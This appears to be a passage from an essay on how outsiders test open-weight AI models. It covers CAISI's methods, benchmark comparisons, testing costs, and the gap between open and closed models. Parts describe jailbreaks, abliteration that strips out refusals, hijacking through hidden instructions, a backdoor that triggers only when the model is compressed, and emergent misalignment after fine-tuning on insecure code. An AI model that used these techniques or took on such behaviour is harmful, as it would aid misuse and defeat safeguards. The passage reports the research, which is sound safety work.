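That makes at least four teams in eleven weeks, which is a good deal of scrutiny, but all four concentrated on hacking.

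Academic tests vary more in subject and in speed. Eleven days after R1 appeared, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had put 50 harmful requests to it, using an automated method of getting round refusals, and that all 50 had succeeded. The test cost less than $50. Fifty requests is a small sample, but if the true success rate had been 94 per cent or lower, the chance of all 50 succeeding would have been less than 5 per cent. About ten months after Qwen2.5 came out, Wu and colleagues reported that it had memorised test questions, although anyone could have run their completion test on the day the model was released.

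Less famous models get less attention. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, although it noted that the model had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as R1, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. But Hugging Face hosts far too many models for any institute to examine more than a handful.

### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI describes its method most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It warns that the model might give different results, especially on safeguards, when run through Z.ai's service or anyone else's. It accessed the closed American baseline models through their APIs.

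CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. Before reporting new scores, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had made the model perform worse. This simple precaution would have prevented several of the confusions over benchmarks in 2023 and 2024.

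CAISI then combines the results of many tests into one score per model, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an examination question. The probability that model i solves task j is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Software fits both values to the full table of successes and failures. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

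CAISI applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. These are some of the results, in per cent except for the last row:

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (not public) | Programming | 44 | 60 | 78 |
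| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Overall ability | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

According to the formula, on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both could have reported every score correctly, because DeepSeek reported the tests on which V4 did well, while CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. The gap between the models is small on well-known public tests and large on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions a developer can't easily have trained on. Contamination would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because the public tests are nearly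 too easy for all these models, which leaves little room for a better one to score higher.

### How far to trust the results

CAISI has a political task as well as a technical one. In the plan behind the evaluations, the White House told it to assess models from China, and when the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI "dominates". An advantage of open models is that sceptics can rerun the public tests on the same weights, although nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench.

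*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. This gives some independent support to CAISI's earlier comparison of GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so they could share some blind spots, but they used mostly different tasks.

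Even one institute's scores for the same model can vary. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Six days later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on the same test. The difference is larger than the published standard error of 0.9 points, and no explanation is given. It doesn't affect the comparison with Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent, but it would matter to anyone who treated a three-point gap as meaningful.

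CAISI also tests for things a developer would be unlikely to put in a model card. When it asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the answers matched about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English. An American customer who tested the model only in English would have missed most of these matches.

### What Washington may stop testing

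News reports in August 2026 said the US administration would leave open-weight models out of its safety testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had decided not to publish its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell exactly what such an exclusion would cover.

Any exclusion of open models has not stopped CAISI from testing them after release, since its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out in September. An exclusion would matter most before release, when a test that finds a serious danger could still prevent the release. A government needs the company's cooperation to examine a closed model at any stage, but anyone, including a government, can download an open model once it is released.

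The centre's future is unclear. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that it has no permanent director, that officials have asked it to report informally to a White House office, and that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST lists the GLM-5.3 assessment and newer guidance documents among its publications, so the story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong. But the models named in the evaluations on that list since mid-2025 are all Chinese, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the best-known American open-weight model of the period, appears in them only as a baseline.

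### What a test costs

The weights of GLM-5.2 are free, but the computer to run them isn't. The model has 753 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion for each token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The smaller number makes it faster but saves no memory, because any of the weights may be needed for the next token. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the arithmetic for three kinds of work is roughly:

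| Task | Bytes per weight | Memory needed | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the 8-bit version | 1 | 753 GB | 6 |
| Run the 16-bit version | 2 | 1,506 GB | 11 |
| Fine-tune every weight by the standard method | About 16 | 12,048 GB | 86 |

These are minimums, since a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In practice, the 8-bit version fits on one server with eight chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $576 a day. Fine-tuning every weight would take eleven such servers and cost more than $6,000 a day. Methods that train only a small set of added weights cost much less, and many of the tests that need access to the weights can use them.

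Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At 8 bits per weight, it would need 20 H200 chips, spread over three servers, just to load.

A tester who needs only replies can pay by the token instead. The British institute's largest hacking test gives a model up to 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. One attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' advertised prices. Ten attempts, the number the institute made, would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 or $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Money is not much of an obstacle to this kind of test, though a shortage of skilled staff or well-designed tasks may be.

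People without the necessary hardware cannot run the tests that read or alter a model's internal activity. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, tries to help. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared computers. A researcher sends in a short program that names the activations to read or change and gets back the results. Many people can share one loaded model, so a student with a laptop can do experiments that would otherwise need a server.

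Students who study models through a facility get most of the benefits of white-box access, but they can study only the models the facility has chosen to load, and they have to trust it to load the right ones.

### What changes between the download and the user

A hosted service may run something other than the published file. People who run a model themselves also change it, usually on purpose, and there are three common ways to do this.

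Compression is the most common change and is fairly harmless at moderate levels. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues, in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Models compressed to an 8-bit floating-point format, the kind CAISI used for GLM-5.2, lost essentially no accuracy, while those compressed to an 8-bit whole-number format lost 1 to 3 per cent. A score from the original file should therefore be a decent guide to how a well-made 8-bit copy will perform.

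Accuracy on ordinary tests doesn't show whether a compressed model is safe. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in *Mind the Gap* (2025) by building models that misbehave only when compressed. Compression rounds each weight, so many slightly different originals produce the same compressed file. An attacker can train a model to do harm, then adjust its full-size weights until it behaves well, keeping each weight close enough to its earlier value that rounding restores the harmful version. The team did this with GGUF, a format that hobbyists use to run models on their own computers. Compression raised the rate at which the models wrote insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points, an increase that a laboratory testing only the full-size file would have missed.

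This was a deliberate attack. Still, anyone who relies on an outside test should ask which file the testers ran, and auditors should test the compressed versions that people download.

Fine-tuning can change far more. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples dealt only with programming, but afterwards, on a selected set of open-ended questions, the model gave disturbing answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model never did so on these questions. The effect also appeared in open-weight models, although it was weaker in most of them. The problem isn't confined to open weights, since GPT-4o is a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune. But OpenAI knows who is doing the training and can look at their data.

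Some people modify a model to remove its refusals. One popular technique, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. This requires no training. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

The third kind of change alters what surrounds the weights, such as the prompt, but not the weights themselves. For mathematics questions, Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. When CAISI left it out, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent, so a user who doesn't know about the prompt will get worse performance from the same weights.

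Whether a test result applies to the copy someone is using therefore depends on the claim. If a model can do something dangerous, modified copies usually can too. Evidence that it refuses to do something is a poor guide to how modified copies behave, since removing refusals is one of the main reasons people modify models. Results for ordinary performance are a reasonable estimate as long as the user's copy and settings are close to the tester's.

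### Closed products have the opposite problem

Much of a closed product's safety comes from outside the model, through filters, monitoring and the power to ban customers. A tester who examined only the weights would therefore underestimate how hard the product is to misuse.

CAISI measured the American models' abilities with the companies' outer safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It measured the models' safeguards with the outer ones on, as they are for the public. GLM-5.2 had no outer safeguards in either case, because someone who downloads it gets none.

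GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round refusals. Some jailbreaks also made its answers less detailed, so a user who got past the refusal would often have gained little. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks without any openly malicious wording, so the first test alone would have made the model look better protected than it was.

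*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models, which Anthropic sells, with their safeguards on. Because the study compared downloadable weights with commercial products, it provides little evidence about which model is better behaved without added safeguards. It is still a fair comparison of what an attacker faces, because an attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without filters.

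### Easy to check and still unsafe

On a new tracker of AI safety risks, leading models differed greatly in how they behaved as autonomous agents, and open-weight models fared worst (Whitehead, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, December 2026).

This is evidence about how safe the models are, not about how easily outsiders can check them. A bad result on a model that anyone can retest is even an example of successful checking.

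Such a result has two possible explanations. The open models may have had less safety training, in which case their developers could improve them and outsiders could use the weights to confirm the improvement. Or the closed models may owe part of their lead to filters that a downloaded file cannot include, and better training would then only partly close the gap. CAISI's comparisons suggest that both are true.

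Open models also differ greatly from one another. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed, an attack called hijacking. Less than a year later, all 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 failed, although it was still easier to hijack than the American models when CAISI used software to search for new attacks. The tests had changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but R1-0528 was much easier to hijack than GLM-5.2 even though outsiders could inspect both models equally well.

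### The strongest models are closed

Open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, though estimates of the gap vary:

| Who made the estimate | Date | Subject | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
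| Sebastian Raschka, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, used Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are the number of months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On short hacking tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On long simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier in November 2025. The estimated gap depends on the task, and a single new release can change it.

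Even a three-month gap affects what open weights can verify, because the most worrying abilities have tended to appear first in closed models. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete attacks on software in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues judged in September that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. In the five months between, nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could have examined the weights of such a model. The gap is also wider than these figures, which leave out the stronger models that companies use internally and have not released.

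### Flaws that nobody can recall

Because a downloaded file doesn't change, a flaw discovered after release stays in every copy. According to the UK institute, a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, ban a user or withdraw the model. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could fix them for every customer at once. Z.ai can release a better-protected successor to GLM-5.3, but anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it.

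The main reply to this objection is the industry letter on Microsoft's website, dated 24 July 2026. Its signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that open models allow many teams to find and fix vulnerabilities. They compare this with open-source software, where they say transparency proved more secure than secrecy.

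The letter doesn't quite claim that wide scrutiny finds flaws sooner, and it offers no data on how fast anyone finds them. Its signatories include companies with a commercial interest in open models, because they publish them, rent out computers to run them or sell the chips. Anthropic, whose researchers published the warning about GLM-5.3, has the opposite interest and didn't sign.

The history of open-source software partly supports the letter. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor hidden in xz, a widely used compression program, about five weeks after the first infected version came out. He was able to do this because he could inspect the program and its source code. But the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, which protected a large share of the world's websites, went unreported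 for two years, until 2014. OpenSSL's code was public during that time, but very few people were paid to look at it.

The record for AI models is just as uneven. Outsiders exposed Reflection 70B in a day and found R1's weak refusals in eleven days, but nobody reported for ten months that Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions. These cases show that outsiders find flaws in open models, sometimes very fast, but not that outsiders find them sooner than a closed developer's own staff and invited testers would. Showing that would require comparing how long similar flaws lasted in open and closed models, which is difficult because companies don't always announce the flaws they find in private.

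Open models differ most from open-source software in how flaws are repaired. When Freund reported the backdoor in xz, the organisations that distribute Linux withdrew the infected versions, and ordinary updates replaced them. Few people had any reason to keep the faulty program. But when a model's flaw is that it will help build an attack, some users want the flaw. Criminals will keep using that model even when other users, such as hospitals, install a safer version. Wide scrutiny is therefore most useful against mistakes that harm the user, such as a vulnerability to hijacking, and much less useful against misuse by the user.

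The best time to test a model for dangerous abilities is before its weights are released. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks to do the same, though Fasano and colleagues still got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques. Until the release, only the developer has the weights, so outsiders need the developer's permission to test the model, as they do with a closed one.
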